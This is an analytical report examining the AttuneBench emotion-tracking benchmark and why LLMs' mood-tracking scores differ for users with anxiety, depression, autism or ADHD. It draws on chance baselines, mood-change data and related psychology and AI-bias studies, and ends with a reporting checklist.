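A larger sample would show whether models really track mood less well for people with these conditions, but not why. Lubrano and colleagues suggest a reason for the opposite result, the higher Composite for participants with anxiety or depression. These participants may have tagged their feelings more often, had larger changes in mood, and reported clearer differences between what the chatbot did and what they wanted, which would have given the models more to be scored on. This is only a hypothesis, since the paper doesn't report how many tags each diagnosis group made or how much their moods changed.

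A richer signal could raise scores in two ways. The feelings may be easier to read, as when someone writes "I'm terrified" rather than "ok". Or the scoring method may give higher scores to users who tag more words, even if the model reads their moods no more accurately. Only the first would mean that chatbots track these users' moods well.

### What a model would score by guessing

Suppose that a model picks 3 of the 20 PANAS words at random on every turn, without reading the conversation. Each word the user tagged then has a 3 in 20 chance of being among the guesses. If the user tagged *k* words, the expected score is

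F1 = 2 × 0.15*k* / (3 + *k*).

| Words the user tagged | Expected matches | Expected Emotion F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.171 |

If a user tags four words instead of one, the score of a model with no skill more than doubles. Three guesses is a realistic number. Judging by their recall and F1, the models predicted roughly 1.9 to 2.6 words per tag, which would be three or four words per tagged turn if those turns averaged 1.5 tags.

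The 11 models' actual scores, from 0.106 to 0.141, fall within the range of this table, but the models were not necessarily guessing, because the chance level depends on how AttuneBench treats untagged turns. If half of the tagged turns had one tag and half had two, random guessing would score 0.098 on them. If the scoring leaves out untagged turns, the best model's 0.141 would be only 1.4 times chance. If it counts them as 0, random guessing would average about 0.06 over all turns, and the best model's score would be 2.4 times chance.

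The notes to AttuneBench's leaderboard don't list the Emotion F1 score that random answers would earn. Another benchmark, *EQ-Bench*, has models rate the intensity of several possible emotions and adjusts its scores so that random answers earn 0, according to EvalScope's documentation.

A similar correction for Emotion F1 would be

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

In an invented example, a model scores 0.14 for users who tag one word per turn and 0.20 for users who tag three. After correction for the chance levels in the table, the scores are 0.07 and 0.06, so the model no longer appears to do better with the second group.

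Random words are a weak baseline, though, because a program that always answers "interested" would score well on any user who tags most conversations that way. A better baseline would score each prediction against the tags that the same user gave on a different, randomly chosen turn, then average the results over many repetitions. That average is the score the model could get from the person's tagging habits alone, and anything above it must come from the conversation itself. Researchers could run this check on saved predictions without paying for new ones. They could also match the groups on tag count, for example by comparing only turns with exactly one tag.

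### Whether the results fit the hypothesis

More tags should raise Emotion VA as well as Emotion F1. If a random pair of words earned half credit on average, and each predicted word could pair with only one tag, three random guesses would score 0.25 for a turn with one tag, 0.40 with two and 0.50 with three. More frequent tagging would also help if untagged turns count as 0. Emotion VA should also rise if the feelings were easier to read.

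Emotion VA fell instead for participants with anxiety or depression. Either these participants didn't tag more, or the models' predictions were so much worse that the extra tags couldn't make up for it. So the hypothesis can't explain the emotion tracking results. Lubrano and colleagues proposed it to explain the Composite, though, and they attribute the fall in Emotion VA to the PANAS vocabulary.

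A richer emotional signal may still explain the rest of the Composite, but only if the answers themselves are more predictable. Accuracy is a proportion, so scoring a model on more answers measures its accuracy more precisely but does not raise it.

As evidence, Lubrano and colleagues point to Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B, the two models whose Composite was lower for participants with anxiety or depression. They write that these two were the least accurate at predicting which reply participants preferred, which suggests that they failed to use the extra signal. In their own table, however, only Qwen was last, at 0.450. Mistral Large was sixth of the 11 models, at 0.517. GPT-5.4 was third from the bottom, at 0.470, yet it gained the most of any model. Across all 11, the rank correlation between preference accuracy and the gain is 0.33, which is well within what chance could produce with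 so few models.

The paper's results for individual participants allow a more direct check. They include both Opus models' accuracy on preferred replies, and the group sizes leave only a few possibilities for which participants reported anxiety or depression. In most of these, Opus 4.7 was about two percentage points less accurate for the anxiety/depression group than for participants without a diagnosis. In the most favourable one, it was 0.3 percentage points more accurate, which would add 0.04 points to its Composite, far less than the actual gain of 2.99 points. For Opus 4.6, the most favourable difference is 0.7 percentage points, also far too small to explain its gain.

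The yes-or-no questions about what participants wanted the chatbot to do give the hypothesis more support. Opus 4.7 was between 1.0 and 7.5 percentage points more accurate on these for the anxiety/depression group, depending on who is counted in it. These participants may have had more predictable wishes, even though their choices between finished replies were no easier to predict. Mistral Large was also more accurate on these questions for this group, by 1.4 to 4.9 points, so it used this part of the signal, and its lower Composite must have another cause. However, one person supplied 50 of the group's 73 conversations, so the predictable wishes may be mostly that person's.

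### Changes in mood during the conversation

The hypothesis also included larger mood changes. Lubrano and colleagues sorted the conversations by how participants' PANAS ratings changed from beginning to end. They added up the ten positive and the ten negative ratings separately and counted a change of at least five points in a total as a shift. In a "mixed" conversation, both totals shifted, usually because the participant reported more positive and more negative feeling at the end.

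| Change in mood | Conversations | Emotion VA | Composite | Accuracy on preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 11 | 0.345 | 55.8 | 0.530 |
| Positive | 71 | 0.286 | 54.5 | 0.532 |
| Stable | 78 | 0.256 | 50.0 | 0.529 |
| Negative | 40 | 0.195 | 52.2 | 0.558 |

The Composite was lowest when mood stayed stable, which fits the idea that models score better when there is more to track. But Emotion VA was lowest when mood got worse, possibly because mood usually improved during the conversations. According to *Analysis*, the average valence of participants' tags rose from 0.02 in the first turn to 0.33 in the fifth, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that predicts improvement would usually be right, but it would do badly in the 40 conversations in which mood got worse.

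The differences in the table could explain both diagnosis results. Conversations in which mood got worse have an Emotion VA 0.061 lower and a Composite 2.2 points higher than stable conversations. If participants with a diagnosis had more negative shifts and fewer stable conversations, they would score lower on emotion tracking and higher overall, as they did.

Research on daily mood gives some support for this. In *Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* (Sultson, Murd and colleagues, 2024), 221 Estonian adults rated their feelings five times a day for a week, on a scale from 0 to 6. Negative feelings typically changed by 0.88 points from one report to the next in people with elevated depressive symptoms, and by 0.51 in the others. For anxiety, the figures were 0.93 and 0.51. Larger swings still predicted symptoms after the researchers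 accounted for how bad people felt on average.

Swings in positive feeling did not predict symptoms in that study. *Bidirectional associations among positive affect, anhedonia and meaning in life* (2025) likewise reports no significant difference in these swings between people with major depression and healthy people. Sultson's participants reported their moods hours apart, though. A person whose mood swings over a day may not feel much worse after half an hour with a chatbot, and a mood that swings more also improves more often.

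How much of the gap could the mix of mood changes explain? The paper doesn't report the mix for each diagnosis group, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit. Assume that models track each type of conversation equally well for everyone. The gap is then largest if the 93 conversations with diagnosed participants include all 40 negative ones and 53 stable ones, leaving the easier types to participants without a diagnosis:

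diagnosed: (40 × 0.195 + 53 × 0.256) / 93 = 0.230

no diagnosis: (25 × 0.256 + 71 × 0.286 + 11 × 0.345) / 107 = 0.285.

The difference is 0.055, about half of the observed 0.109. Even this extreme and very unlikely split leaves the other half unexplained.

It also fails to match the Composite scores. With so many stable conversations, participants with a diagnosis would average 50.9 on the Composite, against 53.6 for the others, but they actually scored 0.84 points higher. To match that difference, their 93 conversations would need many more positive shifts. The split that comes closest while keeping the Emotion VA gap as large as possible gives them all 40 negative conversations, 39 positive ones and 14 stable ones, and produces an Emotion VA gap of only 0.032. The mix of mood changes therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap in emotion tracking if it must also explain the Composite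 difference.

These limits may even be too generous. If most of the negative conversations came from one or two participants whose moods are hard to read for some other reason, they would make the whole type look difficult. To check, researchers could compare the diagnosis groups within each type, for instance stable conversations with stable ones, and then average the four differences using the same weights for both groups. A gap that stays near 0.109 would rule out the mix of mood changes as an important cause.

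### Topics and vocabulary

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?* attributes the gap to "the complexity of emotional expression" in people with these conditions, "not topic difficulty". It is probably right about topic difficulty, since topic explains at most 2.2% of the variation in scores. Conversations about romantic relationships had the lowest Composite, at 49.7, compared with 51.6 to 53.3 for the other nine topics, and were also the hardest for emotion tracking. But they made up only 20 of the 200 conversations.

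The rules for assigning topics provide a stronger argument, because participants could not get the same topic twice and the list had 50 topics, five in each category. The person with 50 conversations, who supplied more than half of the diagnosed group's total, must have discussed every topic once. Romantic relationships made up 10% of this person's conversations, the same share as in the whole dataset, so an unusual set of topics can't explain the scores for those conversations. Conversation length is also unlikely to explain the scores, because no model's Emotion VA differed reliably between short and long conversations.

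A more plausible explanation is that the PANAS words poorly matched what participants felt. *Improving the comparability of momentary affect assessments and accounting for item-specific effects* (2026) reviews the feeling words in 36 datasets of repeated mood reports. The most common positive words were "happy", "relaxed", "contented", "proud" and "confident", and the most common negative ones were "angry", "sad", "anxious" or "afraid", "stressed" and "depressed". The PANAS includes only "proud" and "afraid" from these lists.

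The PANAS works reasonably well as a questionnaire for patients. In *Affectivity in danish patients with emotional disorders*, the total of the negative ratings correlated at 0.51 with a measure of anxiety and 0.52 with one of depression. Unlike a tag, which depends on finding the right word, a total can reflect distress even if no single word fits.

Anyone with the saved predictions could look for this difference by comparing the models' errors on the final PANAS ratings between diagnosis groups, before AttuneBench's adjustment for bias. If models predict those ratings equally well for both groups but still do worse on one group's tags, the tagging is a more likely cause than the users' feelings. Letting people use their own words would test the vocabulary directly.

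### Feelings that are less distinct or less openly expressed

People also differ in how finely they distinguish their feelings, which psychologists call emotion differentiation or emotional granularity. *The role of emotional granularity in emotional regulation, mental disorders, and well-being* (Erbas, Gendron and Fugate, 2022) contrasts someone who leaves a conversation with a friend feeling "bad" with someone who knows that she feels guilty and can call to apologize. If a participant uses "upset", "nervous" and "scared" more or less interchangeably, no model can reliably predict which one she will tag.

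To measure how well people distinguish their feelings, Thompson, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion Differentiation in Current and Remitted Major Depressive Disorder*, asked 215 adults to rate 12 feelings five times a day for two weeks. If someone's ratings of sadness, anger and nervousness always rose and fell together, the researchers took this as a sign that the person did not distinguish them well. Scores for negative feelings, where higher means more distinct, were 0.43 in people with current depression, 0.46 in people who had recovered from it and 0.56 in people with no history of mood or anxiety disorders.

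The difference is real but modest, as group membership explained only about 4% of the variation between people. Recovered participants scored nearly as low as depressed ones, which is relevant because AttuneBench's diagnosis groups may include people who have recovered. However, the link between less distinct negative feelings and depressive symptoms disappeared once Thompson and colleagues accounted for how strong the feelings were. Sultson and colleagues found no reliable link with symptoms of either depression or anxiety.

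The evidence suggests that alexithymia, rather than autism itself, explains why some autistic people have less distinct feelings. In *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026) showed 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults pairs of pictures chosen to evoke anger, happiness or sadness. They asked how similar the resulting feelings were, so participants did not have to put those feelings into words. After accounting for alexithymia, they found no difference between the groups in how distinct the feelings were. A 2013 study led by Erbas had found less distinct feelings in autistic adolescents, but it did not account for alexithymia.

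Less distinct feelings should also lower AttuneBench's Emotion F1 much more than its Emotion VA, because they would lead to confusion between similar words, such as "scared" and "nervous". The models' average F1 was 0.13, so exact matches can have contributed only about that much to Emotion VA. If every exact match became a near miss with 85% credit, Emotion VA would fall by 0.02. The observed fall of 0.109 would require larger errors, such as confusing pleasant and unpleasant feelings or missing feelings altogether. Emotion F1 for each diagnosis group would help to settle whether less distinct feelings explain the fall.

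Perhaps the participants knew what they felt but expressed less of it in their messages. Thompson and colleagues also asked people to type a description of how they felt at that moment. About three quarters used at least one emotion word, whether they were currently depressed (76.6%) or had no history of depression (73.2%). Depressed participants were much more likely to use a negative one (66.0% against 26.8%). So depressed people do not generally lack words for their feelings when someone asks. In AttuneBench, the conversation often gave the chatbot no reason to ask, and a participant talking about debt or television could easily leave their feelings out.

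Expression also varies a lot among people with the same diagnosis. For *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (2026), Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues used a small language model to score seven emotions in the messages that 12,043 patients with anxiety or depression sent to their therapists. They sorted the patients into two groups by how these emotions changed over 12 weeks. One group of 3,813 expressed more anger and disgust and was less likely to improve, while the other 8,230 expressed more joy. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, so patients may not naturally fall into exactly two. They also excluded patients with autism and had no comparison group without a diagnosis. Still, the results suggest that people with anxiety or depression don't all write in one typical way.

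Readers who don't know the diagnoses could mark which AttuneBench messages state a feeling openly, to test whether diagnosed participants expressed less. If the gap between the groups disappears when only those messages are compared, the models probably lacked evidence in the other messages. If it remains, either the models misread feelings stated in the text or the tags don't match what people wrote.

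### Inconsistent tags and individual style

Tags that don't match the text may be inconsistent, and any model will score lower on a group that tags less consistently. Keating and colleagues tested the consistency of people's feelings by asking which of two pictures made them angrier, happier or sadder. Someone who ranks picture A above B and B above C, but then C above A, is inconsistent. Autistic and non-autistic participants were equally consistent after the researchers accounted for alexithymia. AttuneBench didn't measure that trait, so inconsistent tags remain a possible cause of low scores for some of its participants. Having people tag the same turns twice would test this.

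Practice may also matter. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021) found in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* that people distinguish their feelings more finely after reporting them many times. The participant with 50 conversations had far more practice than the one with two. If that practice made their tags more precise, the models should have tracked their last ten conversations better than their first ten. This would narrow the gap between the groups, because the participant with 50 conversations has a diagnosis.

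The most prolific participant's personal style is the most obvious alternative to all of these explanations, but it can't account for the whole gap, because Pareto also reports a sharp fall in Emotion VA for the other four people with a diagnosis. However, leaving that participant out leaves only 43 conversations from four people, each of whom may be hard to read for a different reason.

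## What other studies say about these groups

AttuneBench's gap is based on only five people with a diagnosis, so it matters whether other studies find the same gap. An ideal study would repeatedly collect mood reports from people with and without each condition, have a model infer those moods from what the people wrote, and compare its accuracy between groups. Several recent studies did part of this, and their results suggest that LLMs can follow changes in a person's mood moderately well, but they give little evidence on whether a diagnosis affects the models' accuracy.

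### Following one person from day to day

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues had 108 adults aged 18 to 40 record a one-minute video every day for two or three weeks, describing the day's most significant event and how they had felt during it. At the end of each day, participants rated 81 statements about the past 24 hours, such as "I worried about being abandoned", from 0 to 100. The researchers had six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, score the transcripts, which averaged 120 words, for five kinds of psychological difficulty. They then averaged the six models' scores and compared them with the participants' ratings.

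They calculated two kinds of correlation. The between-person correlation shows how well the models distinguish people who are often distressed from people who rarely are. The within-person correlation shows how well they distinguish one person's bad days from her better ones, which is what tracking a mood requires. A model that detected only that Anna is usually gloomier than Ben would have a high between-person correlation but a low within-person one.

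For negative affectivity, the scale closest to mood, the correlations were 0.61 between people and 0.43 within them. The within-person correlation means that the models' scores account for about 18% (0.43²) of the day-to-day variation in what people reported. The averages across all five scales were lower, at 0.42 between people and 0.28 within them. The between-person average is about the same as the agreement that earlier research found between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them.

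These results may overstate how well chatbots track mood. People wrote the diary entries in response to a prompt about how they felt, but someone who talks to a chatbot about debt may never mention their feelings. Constant errors also don't affect a correlation, so a model that rated everyone's distress 20 points too high would get the same correlation.

The paper gives no separate accuracy figures for people with a diagnosis. But the participants had clinical interviews that covered depression, generalised anxiety disorder and social anxiety, so Ringwald and colleagues could probably calculate those figures for anxiety and depression without collecting new data. They also cite two studies of adolescents with anhedonia (a loss of interest or pleasure), in which scores derived from free text about daily events tracked the feelings the adolescents reported at the time.

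*Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* gives further evidence that a depressed person's changing mood shows in their language. The researchers collected speech and mood ratings several times a day from patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, which can change mood quickly. When patients felt better, they used more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones. The analysis counted words and didn't use an LLM. Because all the patients had depression, the study can't show whether their moods are harder to infer than other people's.

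Typed messages may contain fewer clues to depression than speech. In *Fabla*, a study of diary methods, people with higher depression scores used more negative emotion words in voice diaries (a correlation of 0.29 among 73 people), but typed diaries showed no significant link. The evidence is weak because the link in voice diaries was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons.

None of these researchers set out to test how well a model infers the moods of people with ADHD or autism. AttuneBench included people with these conditions but combined them into one group, so none of the studies tested ADHD separately.

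### Symptom severity and the tone of a text

Researchers have more often used language models to estimate how severe someone's depression or anxiety is, and the results depend heavily on the kind of text used. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a model's estimates of social anxiety from interviews correlated at 0.79 with a self-report questionnaire. For depression, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 from Facebook posts and text messages.

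Most chatbot conversations are closer to everyday text than to interviews about symptoms, which give a model an unusual advantage, as they did for the classifiers that Lam and colleagues trained. Neither an estimate of severity nor a clinician's rating can capture shifts in mood between messages.

The signs of depression may also vary with the kind of text. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* collected eight kinds of text from each of 218 adults. No feature of their language was consistently linked to symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the features linked to depression changed from one kind of text to the next. The researchers used word-counting software, which misses much of what an LLM can detect. Still, a model trained on depressed people's diaries might not recognise depression in a conversation about a job interview.

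Some studies measure sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text sounds. LLMs have been good at rating sentiment for years. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, ratings by GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, had a correlation of 0.96 with human readers' ratings. The human ratings also predicted changes in the writers' depressive symptoms. But neither result shows how closely the ratings matched the writers' mood as they wrote.

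In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, users' messages became more positive than those of people who used a general chatbot, but the two groups' own mood ratings did not differ significantly. The trial was small, so it could easily have missed a real difference in mood. Even so, a researcher who analysed only the messages would have concluded that the mindfulness chatbot improved mood more.

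### Autistic and non-autistic people reading each other

The sociologist Damian Milton's double empathy hypothesis offers a reason why models might misread autistic users. It holds that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs both ways because the two groups communicate differently. *ATTUNE*, a paper by Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues that is unrelated to AttuneBench, cites supporting research by Crompton and colleagues. That research found that autistic people passed information to one another as effectively as non-autistic people did, and that breakdowns came when the two groups communicated with each other.

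*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic & Non-Autistic People* tested the hypothesis on emotions. Five autistic and five non-autistic people told stories, and autistic and non-autistic raters estimated how pleasant the storyteller's feelings were as each story went on. The researchers scored how closely these estimates followed the storytellers' own ratings. A score near 1 means the two rose and fell together, and a negative score means they moved in opposite directions. The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores for each storyteller.

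| | Autistic storytellers | Non-autistic storytellers |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic raters | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Non-autistic raters | 0.15 | 0.42 |

If the hypothesis is right, each group should read its own members' emotions best. Autistic raters did somewhat better than non-autistic raters with autistic storytellers, but the two groups did equally well with non-autistic ones. Overall, raters scored about 0.04 higher with storytellers from their own group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). When they judged 12 specific emotions instead, they showed no sign of this advantage (p = 0.56).

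Scores depended far more on the storyteller than on the rater. The two easiest people to read were both autistic (0.78 and 0.70). The hardest was also autistic (−0.49), and raters tended to think this person's feelings were improving when they were getting worse. After the researchers accounted for group membership, about three quarters of the remaining variation in scores was between storytellers and only 2% was between raters. With five storytellers in each group, even the large difference between the columns of the table is not statistically significant (p = 0.40). AttuneBench's small groups have the same problem.

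The hypothesis also suggests a prediction about LLMs, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. A model that learned mostly from non-autistic writing should resemble a non-autistic reader and track non-autistic users better. The low Emotion VA for AttuneBench participants with only autism or ADHD fits this prediction, but forgotten tags or alexithymia could also explain it.

There are two reasons to doubt the prediction. First, LLMs have probably seen a great deal of autistic writing in their training text. Muniganti and colleagues mention an analysis of 740,042 Reddit posts related to autism, more than a person could read. Second, similarity between reader and writer may not help much. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that judges who shared an author's age, gender and race did only slightly better than those who didn't.

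Researchers could test the double empathy explanation by having autistic and non-autistic readers predict the tags of autistic AttuneBench participants. If the autistic readers did clearly better, the messages must contain clues that other readers miss, and a model could perhaps learn them. If they did no better, the explanation would be unlikely.

### Changing only the stated identity

A model's reaction to a label such as "autistic" or "woman" could also cause a gap between groups. Researchers test this by changing only the identity mentioned in a text, so any systematic change in the model's answer must come from the label.

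In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 short descriptions of people in photographs and changed "man" to "woman" or the reverse. They asked six LLMs to pick the person's likely emotions from a list of 26, then tested whether each model chose each emotion more often for one gender.

The researchers interpret significant differences in three of the six models as gender bias. However, only 4 of the 155 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance alone (0.05 × 155). The paper mentions no correction for the number of tests, so these results are not good evidence of bias.

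The results don't rule out an effect of gender either, because the tests compared totals. If changing the gender turned "fear" into "anger" in 50 descriptions and "anger" into "fear" in 50 others, the totals would stay the same even though 100 answers had changed. Comparing the two versions of each description would be a more sensitive test.

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, found larger effects, but their labels described the person judging the emotion. They gave Llama 3.1 405B scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, then had it complete a phrase such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". Its answers were less accurate when it answered as a woman, a Black person or someone with a low income. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it misclassified 26.5% of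 all emotions as frustration.

The model therefore associates some identities with particular emotions. It might make the same mistake about a user who mentions a disability, but this experiment doesn't show that, because nobody in the scenarios had the identity being tested. The researchers also asked 60 people to judge similar scenarios and found some of the same patterns. For example, Black participants were more likely to interpret fear as anger, and so was the model when it answered as a Black person. Only 16 of the participants were Black, so the comparison is rough.

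Neither experiment used a mental health diagnosis as the label. The research on disclosing autism that PsyPost described did, but it measured the advice chatbots gave, not their estimates of mood. Researchers could test those estimates directly by giving a model the messages from the woman with the job interview, with and without the sentence "I have an anxiety disorder", and checking whether it predicts more intense nervousness when the sentence is included.

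Diagnosis labels are unlikely to explain much of AttuneBench's gap, because in the main evaluation the models saw only the conversation and could react to a diagnosis only if the participant mentioned it. The gap must come mostly from what participants wrote, how they tagged it, or how the models interpreted it. Experiments that change only the diagnosis label in a text can't test any of these explanations.

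Comparing real people captures differences in how they express themselves, but it can't isolate the effect of a group label on the model. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, had GPT-4o-mini detect depression in transcripts of interviews with 186 people. Its average accuracy across the depressed and non-depressed groups was 0.79 for women and 0.69 for men. The women and men gave different answers to the interviewer, so the gap could come from what they said or from how the model treated their gender. Some groups were too small to compare. Only three Hispanic participants had depression, so one missed case would lower that group's detection rate by 33 percentage points.

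A second experiment by Herbert and colleagues suggests that the examples a model learns from can matter more than the label. They trained one copy of a small model on 200 descriptions of women and another on 200 descriptions of men, each with the emotions that human annotators had chosen. Both copies then predicted emotions for the same 1,000 descriptions, with all mention of gender removed. The copy trained on women predicted "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 for the copy trained on men. It predicted "disquietment" (unease) 76 times, compared with 188 for the copy trained on men.

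This result is relevant to the double empathy prediction because it shows that training on one group's examples can change how a model interprets everyone. But the women and men were in different situations, and with only 200 examples each, one set may have contained more suffering. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that such imbalances could explain the result.

### Differences in how chatbots reply

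Studies of chatbots' replies can be mistaken for evidence about mood tracking. In *AI in Mental Health* (Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025), eight LLMs answered 20 questions about each of depression, anxiety and stress, such as whether the person needed tests for a diagnosis. The researchers repeated the questions for six user profiles, including "woman", "old" and "university student", and used software to score the emotions in the 2,880 answers.

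The tone of the answers depended strongly on the condition and little on the user profile. Answers about anxiety had an average fear score of 0.974, answers about depression had a sadness score of 0.686, and answers about stress were the most optimistic. These scores don't measure how accurately the models detect users' feelings, because there were no users whose feelings the researchers could check. An answer that explains anxiety has to mention fear, even if the person asking is calm.

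Muniganti and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 Reddit communities in which autistic users described chatbot replies as too neurotypical (suited to non-autistic people) and inconsistent in style. Some wrote special prompts to get better ones. These complaints are a good reason to improve how chatbots reply, but they don't show how often chatbots misread a user's mood, because a chatbot could infer an autistic user's mood correctly and still respond with vague metaphors or five questions at once.

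### What happens in longer conversations

Most AttuneBench conversations have five or six turns, but real conversations can last hours. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested whether models get worse as a conversation grows. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before seeing the results.

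The researchers took 400 statements, some with signs of suicidal thoughts and some without, and inserted them into five real psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. A statement could appear at the start or after as many as 200 turns. Forty-nine LLMs and eight clinicians then decided whether the statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

The models' F1 fell as the number of turns increased in every model family, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

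The decline depended on the content of the preceding conversation, not only on its length, and was largest after adversarial text. Repeating the instructions restored 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts. This suggests that the models could still recognise the statements but followed the original instructions less well after a long conversation. A developer could use this remedy, though an ordinary user wouldn't know to try it.

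A test with five or six turns would miss a decline that appears only later. If people with anxiety return to the same worry over a long conversation, such a decline could affect them more than a short test suggests. But Kalinich and colleagues tested a yes-or-no decision about one statement rather than mood tracking, which could improve over a longer conversation as the model learns how a person usually writes.

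In AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues divided the turns of each conversation into early, middle and late thirds. Observed-behaviour accuracy fell from 0.866 in the early third to 0.832 in the late third, but Emotion VA was highest in the middle third. In a six-turn conversation, each third is only two turns, so these results can't show what happens after 50 or 200 turns.

### Telling the model about the user

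If models misread some users for lack of context, background information might help. The table compares the main evaluation with the 25 conversations for which Lubrano and colleagues also gave the models the participant's screening scores and starting mood. The figures are averages over all 11 models.

| | Conversation only (200 conversations) | With profile and starting mood (25 conversations) |
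|---|---|---|
| Emotion VA | 0.259 | 0.277 |
| Emotion F1 | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| Observed-behaviour accuracy | 0.847 | 0.818 |
| Accuracy on the behaviour the participant wanted | 0.799 | 0.778 |
| Composite | 52.3 | 52.3 |

The average Composite was the same, with slightly better emotion tracking and slightly worse accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. The small gain in emotion tracking may not come from the profile. The conversations were different, and someone who rates herself "nervous" beforehand is more likely to tag "nervous" during the conversation, whatever her screening scores.

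Opus 4.7 had the most promising result. Its Emotion F1 rose from 0.140 to 0.194, much more than the average, and its Emotion VA rose from 0.255 to 0.308. But its accuracy on the behaviour participants wanted fell from 0.767 to 0.685. These results come from only 25 conversations, so they justify repeating the experiment with more people, but not adding screening scores to a chatbot's instructions.

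Background information can also make a model more accurate on average but less fair to individuals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of flat messages such as "it's fine" from users with depression hide distress, compared with 20% of those from other users. A model that isn't given information about users' depression takes these messages at face value, and is correct for 40% of those from depressed users. A model that is given this information and always classifies their flat messages as distress is correct for 60%, but it misclassifies every depressed user who really is fine as hiding distress.

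A good model would treat the diagnosis as weak evidence and give more weight to the conversation. Llama labelled 26.5% of emotions as frustration, which suggests that we can't assume models do this. The diagnosis is also a poor guide to any one person, since the easiest and the hardest storytellers to read were both autistic.

Inferring a profile from someone's messages adds another source of error. Muniganti and colleagues used a keyword program to infer communication preferences, such as a preference for literal language, from posts in autism communities. When they checked a sample by hand, the program was right 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. They suggest letting users set these preferences themselves and change them at any time. For mood, a user could similarly tell the chatbot, "When I write short replies, I'm usually upset." Unlike a diagnosis, that describes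 her own habits, and she can correct it if it's wrong.

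## What an evaluation should report

Readers will get different impressions of AttuneBench's diagnosis results depending on which of its creators' accounts they read first. Lubrano and colleagues report the fall in emotion tracking in the main text of their paper, but the higher Composite only in an appendix. Pareto's announcement and the project's front page, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, both report the fall but not the Composite for these groups. The front page also gives its own explanation for the fall.

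| Account | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lubrano and colleagues, main text | Emotion VA 35% lower for any diagnosis | The PANAS suits these participants less well |
| Lubrano and colleagues, appendix | Composite 2.04 points higher for anxiety/depression | These participants may give a richer emotional signal |
| Pareto | Emotion VA 35% lower for any diagnosis | These users' feelings are harder to read than their behaviour |
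| *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?* | Emotions read less accurately for people with these diagnoses | Complex emotional expression, "not topic difficulty" |

The numbers are compatible because they come from different scores, but the explanations are harder to reconcile. The models may track these users' moods better than their scores suggest if the PANAS lacks the right words for what the users feel, but they may be making real errors if the users express their feelings in complex ways.

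No published analysis tests the front page's explanation. The paper reports scores by topic and by diagnosis, but not by both together. Topics were randomly assigned and had little effect on scores, so the front page is probably right that topic difficulty isn't the cause. But in the appendix, Lubrano and colleagues call the higher Composite "consistent with the topic-effect interpretation" without explaining the phrase.

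The data already exist for a simple test of the paper's front-page claim about complex expression. After each conversation, participants said whether their emotions had been clear and explicitly stated, implied, mixed or conflicted, or unclear. If that claim is right, participants with a diagnosis should have chosen "clear" less often than those without one, but the paper doesn't break these answers down by diagnosis.

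A percentage drop should be reported with the two scores behind it, as Pareto does, because the percentage depends on the baseline. Emotion VA fell from 0.310 to 0.202, which is a drop of 35% relative to the higher score. The distance from a perfect score of 1 grew by only 16%, from 0.690 to 0.798. If guessing would score 0.15 (an invented figure), the models' lead over guessing shrank by about two thirds, from 0.160 to 0.052.

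Pareto's post also says that the drop appeared in all 11 models, but not how many people took part. Someone who reads "11/11 models" could easily imagine a much larger study. Two sentences would have given a fairer picture:

"Across 11 models, Emotion VA averaged 0.202 in conversations with five people who reported a diagnosis and 0.310 in conversations with six who reported none. The Composite averaged 52.8 for the first group and 51.9 for the second. One person in the first group held 50 of its 93 conversations."

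### A checklist, filled in for AttuneBench

Researchers call this kind of comparison a disaggregated evaluation, meaning that it reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that the idea is simple but the design involves many choices. Some affect the results, and others affect people, including those whose data the researchers use. Barocas and colleagues argue that documenting these choices helps others interpret the results.

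The table lists what a comparison of mood tracking should document. "Derivable" means readers can calculate the item from published figures. "Missing" means somebody would have to analyse the released data, run the models again or collect more data.

| What to report | Error it can expose | AttuneBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with and without a diagnosis | Many conversations hide a handful of people | Reported: five and six |
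| People per condition group, and conversations per person | One prolific person determines a group's average | Derivable: three or four people with anxiety/depression, four with autism/ADHD |
| How researchers established the diagnosis | People with undiagnosed conditions count as unaffected | Reported: self-report, not verified |
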